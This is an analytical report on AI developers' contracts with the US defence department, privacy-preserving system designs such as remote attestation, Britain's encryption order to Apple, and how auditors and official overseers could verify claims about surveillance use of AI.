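On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, with no settlement. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

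### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause allowing use "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless claimed that it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and protected them better.

OpenAI's case depends mostly on how it delivers the models, which run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field. OpenAI keeps control of the safeguards and can run and update its own classifiers. It also has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. OpenAI says these arrangements will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It can terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms.

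If the system works as described, it is a real improvement on Claude Gov, where Anthropic could not even see the risk scores. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place. A stronger objection is that a classifier has only part of the relevant information. It might recognise a request to follow thousands of phones, but it couldn't easily determine whether an agency had bought the records or obtained them with a warrant, or whether the phones belonged to Americans. An OpenAI engineer with a clearance could ask, and could raise any concerns with cleared colleagues, but could not tell the public.

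The department accepted this arrangement even though it gave OpenAI more ongoing control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. That suggests the department cared less about who controlled the software than about who decided which uses were acceptable.

### "Unconstrained", "intentionally" and "lawful"

The original surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The authorities are the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other existing rules for intelligence agencies. Almost any internal rule, such as a requirement to record a reason for each search, could make monitoring "constrained". A government lawyer could also argue that records anyone can buy are not "private information".

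On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The department also understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The amendment is much better than the original clause because it deals directly with purchased data, which the original didn't mention, and covers tracking one person as well as a whole population.

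The word "intentionally" is still open to dispute. An agency could search a whole city's location records for one foreign agent and say it had not intentionally surveilled anyone else. The clause also covers only US persons, which in surveillance law mainly means citizens and permanent residents, so it would not protect the suspected spy on a work visa, even while he lives in the United States.

"Lawful" may be the hardest word to check, because the agency's reading of the law may be secret, as it was with bulk telephone records. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws as they exist today, so later changes to the law could not loosen its restrictions. But in the text OpenAI published, only the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons carries the date of a particular version. The surveillance laws appear under their ordinary names, which the department could argue include later amendments.

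In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, the blogger thezvi suggests that OpenAI could accept the clause because it believes anything that would cross its red lines is already illegal. OpenAI has supported this reading by saying that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. That assurance helps only if the department and the public mean the same thing by "mass domestic surveillance". According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, OpenAI also believed that antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about the terms.

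OpenAI's principles for all its national security partnerships, published in July 2026, rule out mass domestic surveillance, which they say includes "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". They also rule out using AI to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights. They protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, so they would cover the man on the work visa. However, they do not specify who must authorise the monitoring. If an agency's own lawyers can authorise it, the word "unauthorized" excludes little that is not already unlawful.

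In the principles, OpenAI also accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It argues that public bodies, not a company, should oversee the government, and says it should not deploy powerful systems where no suitable body can do so. This division of work is reasonable if those bodies get access to the system. OpenAI also expects its decisions on particular cases to form "case law". It promises to share these decisions within the company, subject to legal and security duties, but to tell the public only about resulting changes to the principles. Outsiders could therefore read the word "unconstrained" without knowing how OpenAI had applied it.

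### One purchase of location data

Suppose a military intelligence office buys a year of location records from a data broker. The records cover hundreds of thousands of phones in one American city and identify each phone by an advertising number instead of a name. Searching them by hand would be impractical, but a model with suitable tools could pick out the phones present at a protest, trace each one to a home address, and match the addresses to property records. The office would then have a list of names without having asked a judge or the developer for approval.

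An agency's lawyers might well conclude that it can legally buy and use people's location data without a warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read that ruling as covering data it bought. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a developer that objected would have to argue that the agency was wrong about the law.

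Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would give it a better argument, because the office is analysing the movements of a whole city. The office might reply that searching records it already owns is not surveillance. Anthropic presumably hoped to avoid such a dispute by asking for an explicit promise about commercial data. Its public usage policy covers this kind of analysis, but governments can get different terms. Under Google's public policy, the argument would again be about what is lawful.

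OpenAI's amended clause applies most clearly to the protest search. The office is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, and the advertising numbers are identifiable because the phones can be traced to people's homes. The clause helps less if the office searches the same records for a suspected foreign spy, because the office could describe everyone else in the data as incidental.

| Wording | Identifying people at a protest | Searching everyone's movements for a foreign spy |
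|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed if the agency considers it legal | Allowed if the agency considers it legal |
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Probably banned | Probably banned, but open to dispute |
| OpenAI's original clause | Unclear, since internal rules might count as constraints | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI's amended clause | Banned | Unclear, because of "intentionally" and "deliberate" |
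| OpenAI's July principles | Banned if the aim is retaliation, otherwise unclear | Probably allowed if someone has authorised it |

These readings rest on short published phrases, which the full contracts may define more precisely. A favourable reading would also help a developer only if it knew about the search. Under the Claude Gov arrangement, Anthropic would not have known. OpenAI's classifiers or engineers might detect the search if the office used a deployment they could monitor.

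### Other suppliers and the NSA

The department had alternatives to Anthropic. On 23 February xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems for "all lawful uses". In May the department reached agreements with eight companies. If those contracts follow Hegseth's January instruction, they allow any lawful use too.

OpenAI announced in March that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a "new agreement". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling this "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract. OpenAI and the department can therefore agree to end the exclusion, and the public might not hear of it if the new terms were classified.

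The NSA's relationship with Anthropic is less clear. The agency is part of the department that labelled Anthropic a risk, yet Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun using the company's Mythos model around April. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 later in June, after the White House imposed limits.

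These reports are good evidence that the NSA has used Anthropic's models, but they do not show that the two have a contract restricting surveillance. The agency may not have needed an ordinary purchase to get access. Anthropic told the court that it had given government partners access to Mythos and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. Engineers inside the agency might see more of how it uses the model than Anthropic could see with Claude Gov, though secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell. It is not publicly known whether the NSA accepted Anthropic's proposed limit on commercial data when it began using Mythos.

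## Designs that leave a company less to hand over

A company cannot hand over data it does not have, even under a secret order. The messaging service Signal is the standard example. On 5 October 2026 federal prosecutors in Washington gave it three days to produce account information for four phone numbers. Three had no account. For the fourth, Signal supplied the date and time someone created the account and the date it last connected to Signal's servers. The prosecutors also wanted the time of that connection, which Signal doesn't record. According to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), the standard instructions also asked for images of cheques and deposit slips, apparently because someone had written them for banks.

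Signal has so little because it encrypts messages end to end. The sender's phone encrypts each message with keys that only it and the recipient's phone hold, so the servers pass on text they cannot read. Contacts, groups and profile names get the same protection, according to Signal's *Government Requests*, which lists replies since 2016. An earlier subpoena from the same court covered 37 numbers, and Signal had relevant data for six (Signal, 2026). A one-year gag order came with that subpoena, so the people concerned could not learn of it at first. Encryption still protected their messages, which a warrant canary or a transparency report could not have done.

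In November 2026 Google DeepMind published computer-checked proofs that Signal's code for one-to-one chats keeps its main security properties even against an attacker who controls the network and the servers. The proofs do not cover group chats. They apply only to one published version of the code, so they would not help if a government forced Signal to send users an altered app.

### Why a chatbot is harder

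Signal's servers only have to deliver messages, but a chatbot's model computes its reply from the words of the prompt, so the prompt has to be readable wherever the model runs. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted, but their methods have been far too slow for a large chatbot. Apple has the same difficulty when several people edit a shared document at once. Its servers need the document's encryption keys to coordinate the changes, so the editors' devices upload them.

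The simplest protection is to delete chats quickly. Some developers offer business customers "zero retention", meaning they do not store prompts or replies after answering. If the suspected spy had used such a service, a warrant for last year's chats would produce almost nothing. A FISA order for live surveillance would still work, because his prompts would pass through the developer's machines in readable form. Zero retention also means that the service cannot save chat history or remember earlier chats, and that the developer has less evidence when it investigates misuse.

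A developer can keep the history but encrypt it with a key stored only on the user's devices. Proton, a Swiss email company, does this with chats from its Lumo assistant. A warrant for the man's old chats would then produce text nobody at the company could read. But the model still has to process each new prompt unencrypted, along with any part of an old chat he continues, so the company could copy them then if a court ordered it to. A user who loses every device and recovery key also loses the history.

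### Secure hardware and remote attestation

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's phone. It is designed to keep prompts from Apple even while Apple's servers process them. The phone sends a prompt only after checking what software the server is running, a process called remote attestation.

1. When a server starts, its security chip computes a fingerprint of the software. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
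2. The chip signs the fingerprint, together with the server's public encryption key. The private key it signs with never leaves the chip, and a certificate from Apple shows that the chip is genuine.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot quietly change or remove old ones.
4. If the fingerprint is there, the phone encrypts the prompt so that only a server that passed the check can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
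5. The server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns an encrypted reply and deletes the data.

The approved software gives Apple's administrators no way to log in, and outside researchers can inspect each release. The phone sends its requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The phone uses tokens that don't identify the user to prove that it may use the service. The relay and tokens make it hard for Apple to send one suspect's prompts to an altered server.

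If a court secretly ordered Apple to copy the man's prompts, Apple could write server software that did so, but phones would reject it unless Apple added it to the public log, where researchers might discover what it did. This protects users much better than a promise not to look. It still depends on somebody examining the releases, and on Apple, which makes both the phones and the chips. A government could order Apple to change the phone's software so that it skipped the check or copied the prompt before encrypting it.

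Secure chips can also fail. In 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access, which a government could get by ordering a data centre to let government engineers in.

Other companies have built similar systems. Meta has one for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, at first for a few features on its Pixel phones. Anthropic published research on the technique the same year. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it planned to encrypt ChatGPT conversations on users' devices, but it was still handing over readable chats in response to most requests for content.

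One reason for developers to hesitate is that their staff review conversations to catch misuse. A classifier can run inside the secure hardware, but if nobody may read the conversations it flags, the developer will find it harder to enforce its use restrictions.

### Models on the user's own machine

A person who downloads a model and runs it at home sends no prompts to any developer. To read them, an agency would have to seize the computer, hack into it or find a copy elsewhere. However, the most capable models are not available for download, and the largest downloadable ones need expensive hardware. Other companies may also still receive some of the data. If the model searches the web, the search company receives the queries, and if the computer backs up its files online, the backup company may be able to read the chats.

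Every design that involves a company leaves some metadata, or information about the conversation other than its contents. A developer that sells subscriptions knows who pays, and it usually knows when and from which IP address they connect. The government could therefore use an NSL to obtain the man's name, address and length of service. Traffic can also reveal something about the contents. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that an eavesdropper could often use the size and timing of data packets to tell whether an encrypted chat was about a chosen topic.

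| Design | Can the company hand over old chats? | Can it copy new ones? | What else it may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Yes | Yes | Account, payment and connection records |
| Zero retention | No | Yes | The same |
| History encrypted with the user's key | Only in unreadable form | Yes | The same |
| Secure hardware | No, if it keeps no history | Only by changing software that outsiders can inspect, or by defeating the hardware | Account records, and connection records unless a relay hides them |
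| Model on the user's machine | No | No | Perhaps a record of the download |

### Britain's order to Apple

The table assumes that the law lets a company keep its design. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that such a notice requires the company to be able to help when a warrant arrives, but does not itself authorise surveillance. That help can include removing encryption the company has applied. The company may not reveal the notice without permission.

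Apple received a British order because of Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of its iCloud storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to users' iCloud backups, so it can decrypt them for investigators. With the feature on, only the user's own devices hold the keys. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the order required Apple to be able to provide this data for users anywhere in the world. Later that month, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain.

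The withdrawal affected ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes. Apple kept end-to-end encryption for iMessage, FaceTime and 15 other kinds of data. It said it could not switch the feature off for existing users, but would give them a period to do so themselves if they wanted to keep their accounts. By late November 2026 it had still not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The government quickly stopped new users from getting the protection, but existing users apparently still had it nearly two years later.

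Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Britain's Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. By then the notice had angered the US government. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In August she announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data.

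Apple's American customers may have received that concession because of a leak. The notice barred Apple from discussing it freely, even with the US government. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the notice further with Congress, according to Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who heard the latest stage of the case.

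The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Britain had issued a new order the previous month. Privacy International, a campaign group that has brought its own case, says in *PI Apple TCN Challenge* that this second order reportedly targeted only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple filed another in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, although the Home Office had argued that admitting this would damage national security. The judges found that officials had already told newspapers about the notice with authorisation from ministers, senior officials or special advisers. They wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic" knew about it, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. Keenan and Basri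 call this the first time a court has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes. The confirmation came only after a leak, US pressure and careless briefings, and the notice's contents are still secret.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hold a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and one question will be whether the government can use these notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If the government can, a notice might also stop an AI developer from making itself unable to read British users' prompts, provided the developer counts as a telecommunications operator under the act. The closest American law, from 1994, requires telephone carriers to make their networks capable of being wiretapped but exempts online information services.

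*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson defended the notice by saying Apple had helped the police for years and now simply had to "maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson added that such decisions belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". This is a fair argument against letting Apple alone decide what investigators can reach. But for most of two years the government would not confirm to voters that it had made the decision. And if Apple keeps the keys, hackers who break into its systems or another government with a court order might be able to use them too.

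### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can undo a deletion policy without requiring any new technology. OpenAI had told ChatGPT users that it would normally erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it had a legal duty to keep them. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to know whether the deleted chats contained evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Willison (2025) noted that the order covered temporary chats and outputs to paying business customers that OpenAI had previously deleted after 30 days.

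OpenAI's chief operating officer called the chat-preservation order an "overreach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data*. The company's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to preserve new outputs from certain accounts and what it had already saved, except data from Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI said the order had never affected business customers with zero-retention agreements, since it had no logs of theirs to delete.

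The newspaper separately demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI fought the demand, lost before the district judge, and then complied, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The conversations came from a sample that predated the preservation order, and OpenAI removed identifying details before handing over the data.

The preservation order was public, and OpenAI's opponent was a newspaper with no police powers. But while OpenAI held the extra chats, investigators with a warrant could have asked for them too. If a judge secretly made a similar order for one account, the user could delete a chat and have no way of knowing that the company still had it. A developer that never stores chats is in a stronger position, since a court would have to order it to start recording them.

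### When the government runs the model

All these designs protect people who type into a chatbot from the company that runs it, but they do nothing for people whose records a government analyses with its own copy of the model. The city residents whose location records a military intelligence office bought never sent the developer a prompt, and they hold no key to the data. The user in that case is the intelligence office, so secure hardware would hide its searches from the developer. Anthropic already could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. With Private Cloud Compute's design, a developer could be equally unable to see a government customer's searches on the developer's own servers.

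## What an auditor could verify

A developer that is barred from telling the public about a secret order or a classified contract could let an independent auditor look at its records instead. Internet companies have tried something similar through the Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, whose members are companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. The companies promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments make demands, and outside assessors review how they do this every two or three years.

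### The Global Network Initiative

GNI published its first full assessments in January 2014, covering Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. The law firm Foley Hoag and the accounting firms KPMG and PwC carried them out by studying how the companies had handled actual government requests involving search, email, and photo and video sharing. GNI concluded that all three companies were making a good-faith effort to follow its principles.

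The independent assessors of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo could not examine how the companies responded to US national security requests, because the law barred the companies from disclosing anything about those requests, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014). Human Rights Watch (2014) noted that this excluded the kinds of surveillance Snowden had just revealed. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that the companies also withheld some information as confidential legal advice. An auditor at an AI developer would have the same problem, since secret orders go to the legal department.

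EFF, which had helped write GNI's principles, left the group in October 2013, three months before the results came out. EFF wrote that it could no longer sign joint statements with companies that were barred from telling it how the government had interfered with their security. It doubted that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover such interference.

Yahoo's case supports that doubt. On 7 July 2016 the Global Network Initiative (2016) announced that its board had found Yahoo and four other companies compliant. Three months later Reuters revealed Yahoo's 2015 email scan. The finding may still have been correct on the evidence the board had. The assessors reviewed Yahoo's policies and a selection of cases, and Yahoo could not lawfully have shown them a secret court order.

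The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has since expanded its assessments. In the 2021–22 round, assessors examined 11 companies, conducted 114 interviews and studied 88 cases, according to its report *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023). They read internal documents in secure settings, could spend up to six months on a company, and had to say whether they had received enough information. But the same confidentiality limits remained. GNI also does not treat the cases as a representative sample or judge how companies handled individual cases.

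Companies have considerable influence over their Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessments. Each company picks its assessor from an approved list, and the two agree on the final choice of cases. If they leave out a case that GNI's other members suggested, the assessor's report must explain why. Under the *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), the company may also draft most of the answers, which the assessor then verifies. Every company assessed passed in 2014 (three companies), 2016 (five) and 2021–22 (11), so a pass reveals little about how companies differ. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, the 15 companies due for assessment in the current round include Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

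An auditor could assess whether a company is prepared for a secret order by checking who receives such demands, whether a lawyer must look for grounds to object, and who can approve a change to a safeguard. The auditor could also give the legal department a mock order and observe how it responds. A gag order doesn't prevent any of these checks, because none of them involves a real demand.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

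Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In 2025 the company had to find out whether the Israeli military was breaking that rule on Azure, its cloud platform. This is the best public example of a company auditing a government customer's compliance with a surveillance ban.

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported on its first review of whether Israel's defence ministry had breached its terms. Its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and found no breach. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

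On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The journalists had 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, along with leaked Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, were on servers in the Netherlands. The journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Some Israeli sources said the system had saved lives by preventing attacks, and the military said it followed international law. Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance.

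Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators searched Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that they had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the storage and AI services concerned. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access".

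Microsoft's cut-off probably did little to stop Unit 8200's surveillance. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, relays Israeli press reports in which military officials said the unit had expected the move and backed up its data. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud.

In May 2026, EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. Microsoft later released its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which did not change the factual findings from September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that nobody had examined the stored data, so Microsoft never established exactly what it contained. The summary also did not mention that the head of Microsoft Israel had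 left. The Israeli newspaper Globes had reported that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

The second review probably succeeded where the first had failed because the journalists had told the investigators which unit, country and kind of data to look for. The investigators could then check storage bills and emails. An AI developer has similar records of how much text a customer's models process, which tools they use and what help its engineers provide. If a military office ran a model over a year of location records for a whole city, its bill might rise sharply. But the bill would also rise sharply if the office translated a large archive of foreign newspapers, so the auditor would need to ask what the work was for. On a classified network, a contractor or the agency might hold the billing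 details instead of the developer.

### Which claims outsiders can check

Three kinds of reviewer might check a developer's claims. A public auditor has no security clearance and can publish what she finds. A cleared auditor is a private expert whom the government allows to see classified information. A government inspector, such as an inspector general or an investigator for a congressional committee, has authority to seek an agency's records. The table lists what each could obtain if the developer cooperated fully.

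| Claim | Evidence needed | Public auditor | Cleared auditor | Government inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We received no order to alter safeguards" | Every order served on the developer and its cloud host, and the history of changes to safeguards | No, because a gag could hide an order | Only if the government permits it | Yes, from the files of the agencies she oversees |
| "No safeguard is switched off for any account" | The current settings of every account | Only for accounts not covered by a gag or classification | Also for classified accounts, if the agency agrees | Yes, for her agency's accounts |
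| "The deployed model is the evaluated model" | Matching fingerprints of the model and the software around it | Yes, on a public service built for such checks | Also on a classified network, if the agency agrees | Yes, with technical help |
| "No mass surveillance occurs on this deployment" | Prompts, outputs, the source of the data and the legal reasoning | No, if the deployment is classified | Only if the agency opens its logs | Yes, if the agency kept adequate logs |
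| "Nobody uses our model for mass surveillance" | Records of every use of every copy | No | No | No |

A developer's claim that it has received no secret surveillance order is hard to check even when it is true. The developer can open all its files to a public auditor, but she can't tell a complete set from one that lawyers have already censored. She could ask every year whether the company has received an order and report if it stops answering, but her report would work like a warrant canary and carry the same legal risk.

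To verify the claim about mass surveillance on one deployment, an auditor needs an agreed definition of the term as well as evidence, because two auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether they show mass surveillance. A developer that wants this claim verified should define the term in its contract and give examples.

### Logs, signatures and attestation

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards. This depends on what the developer prepares in advance, such as documentation, traceable data and system logs. The paper finds that AI developers often treat documentation as optional because the work moves so fast.

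An access log records who opened a user's data or changed a setting, and when. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, nobody can delete or edit an old entry without causing a mismatch in the fingerprints. An auditor who found an entry showing that someone had switched off a classifier for one account could ask why. Under a gag order, the developer would have to keep that entry from her, though she might notice the gap. On a classified network the agency controls the logs, and even the developer may be unable to read them, as with Claude Gov's risk scores.

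Signed model versions let an auditor compare the model that evaluators tested with the one customers use. The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights and signs it, and changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint. Classifiers and hidden instructions can change how the product behaves without changing the weights, so the signed record has to cover them too. A signature proves only that the developer approved a version, so it would still be genuine if a court had ordered the developer to build and sign a weaker one.

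A public software log, like the one Apple uses for its private AI servers, would help an auditor notice if a developer gave one customer a different version. But an intelligence agency probably wouldn't let a developer list the software on the agency's secret network.

Remote attestation gives an auditor a fingerprint of the software a server is running, but it can't show what the software is used for. If an agency runs an approved model with every safeguard on, the fingerprint is the same whether an analyst asks the model to summarise shipping reports or to match phones at a protest to home addresses, because the prompt and the data are not part of the software. The fingerprint can therefore support a claim that the agency is running the model that was evaluated, but not a claim that the model isn't used for mass surveillance. To check how the model is used, an auditor needs the prompts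 and the data, which the agency has the strongest reasons to keep secret.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews can reveal purposes that software checks miss, because an engineer may know why a customer wanted a change. But the auditor has to interview the right people. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees in its first review without uncovering what the journalists learned from their 11 sources and the leaked documents. If only a lawyer and two engineers know about an order and are gagged, they would have to refuse to answer, and an auditor might interview a hundred of their colleagues and get honest answers that reveal nothing about it.

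*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests requiring at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that their company is following the rules. The proposal is meant for an international halt to research on superintelligent AI, but a developer could use it for statements about safeguards. Requiring several signatories would make it harder for one manager to hide a voluntary deal with an agency. The method would work less well for a secret order, because all the signatories might sincerely believe a false statement.

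Whistleblowers can report a violation without an auditor asking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that whistleblower programmes were relatively simple and ready to use, while many technical methods still needed research. It rates the programmes' effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In the surveillance cases of the past 25 years, leaks and insiders did far more than audits to inform the public.

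An employee's safe options for raising a concern depend on what she knows. After the Azure investigation, Microsoft set up Trusted Technology Review, a channel where employees can anonymously report that a technology may be breaking company policy. It suits a concern about an ordinary customer, but an employee who used it to describe a classified programme could break the law. Under a 1998 law, staff of companies that work for intelligence agencies can take urgent concerns about classified activities to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. The exceptions to an NSL gag do not mention inspectors general or Congress, so an engineer with doubts about an NSL would be wise to consult a lawyer first.

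California's SB 53 also protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The law was written to address threats such as biological weapons and loss of control, and it would probably not cover an employee who reported that an agency was tracking protesters.

Scher recommends financial rewards for whistleblowers, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This approach is harder to apply to government surveillance, because an agency that breaks a developer's surveillance clause may not pay a penalty that could fund a reward.

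### Auditors with security clearances

A developer could hire auditors who already have clearances or get some of its own staff cleared. But a clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information, and the agency still decides what to show them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic still had no direct view of how the department used Claude.

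The contract would have to give the auditor a right to see particular records, such as a random sample of prompts and every change to a safeguard. It should also say what happens if the agency refuses. The government would reasonably want to vet the auditor and approve anything she published, since even a short description of the prompts could reveal a target. As a compromise, both sides could agree in advance on a few standard public statements, including "I did not receive the access I needed". The agency could accept that wording more easily than a detailed criticism, and readers would still learn that something had gone wrong.

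A clearance can also divide an employee's loyalties. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's investigation examined whether staff in Israel felt torn between the company and the military. Microsoft has since begun reviewing how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An auditor whose career depends on a clearance has a similar reason to avoid offending the government that granted it.

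### The official overseers

The FISC can refuse to approve a surveillance programme, but it depends heavily on the government to report its own violations. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Washington Post that the court could not investigate violations itself. In 2011 another of its judges, John Bates, complained that the government had disclosed a third substantial misrepresentation about a major programme in less than three years. The FISC has no general authority over an agency that buys location records and analyses them with a model, so it would not normally examine the kind of surveillance that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about.

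Inspectors general are better placed to check that. They work inside the agencies and can demand documents, question staff and examine classified systems. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had misused national security letters and underreported their number to Congress. The NSA's inspector general wrote the leaked draft report on the telephone carriers. The independence of inspectors general has since become less secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, whose office would be a natural choice to investigate the Pentagon's use of AI. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued.

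Congressional committees can hold secret hearings, subpoena officials and cut off a programme's money. They are the only overseers who can change the law. But members who object to a classified programme, as Senator Wyden did to the bulk collection of telephone records, have to persuade colleagues in private, without the public pressure that usually moves Congress.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent bipartisan agency, reviews national security programmes and can publish its conclusions. In January 2014, after Snowden's leaks, it concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the telephone records programme. A federal appeals court agreed 16 months later. The board can't always publish what it learns. The ACLU filed a Freedom of Information Act request for one of its reports on NSA spying, significant portions of which were unclassified. In January 2025 President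 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member when it needed three for a quorum. Without a quorum, the board could not formally open a new investigation into how agencies use AI.

### OpenAI's programme and other proposals

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a programme to help official overseers keep up with agencies' use of AI. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), the company will provide $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products over the following year. It also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind a government decision. The overseers will keep control of the evidence and findings, which only authorised officials will see.

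The tools could help a small inspector general's office, which can't read millions of prompts by hand. It could use a model to pick out searches that covered whole cities and then read those itself. But the programme gives overseers no new legal powers, and it will help only if the agency keeps complete logs and the overseer is willing to ask for them. Using OpenAI's model to look for misuse of OpenAI's model could also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible", which would let the inspector use a competitor's.

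OpenAI holds that public bodies should do the overseeing, so the public must depend on some overseers whom the president can dismiss. The company says it will judge the programme partly by whether the public has stronger reasons to trust the government's use of AI. Only officials will see the findings, so the public would have little evidence for that judgement unless the overseers published summaries.

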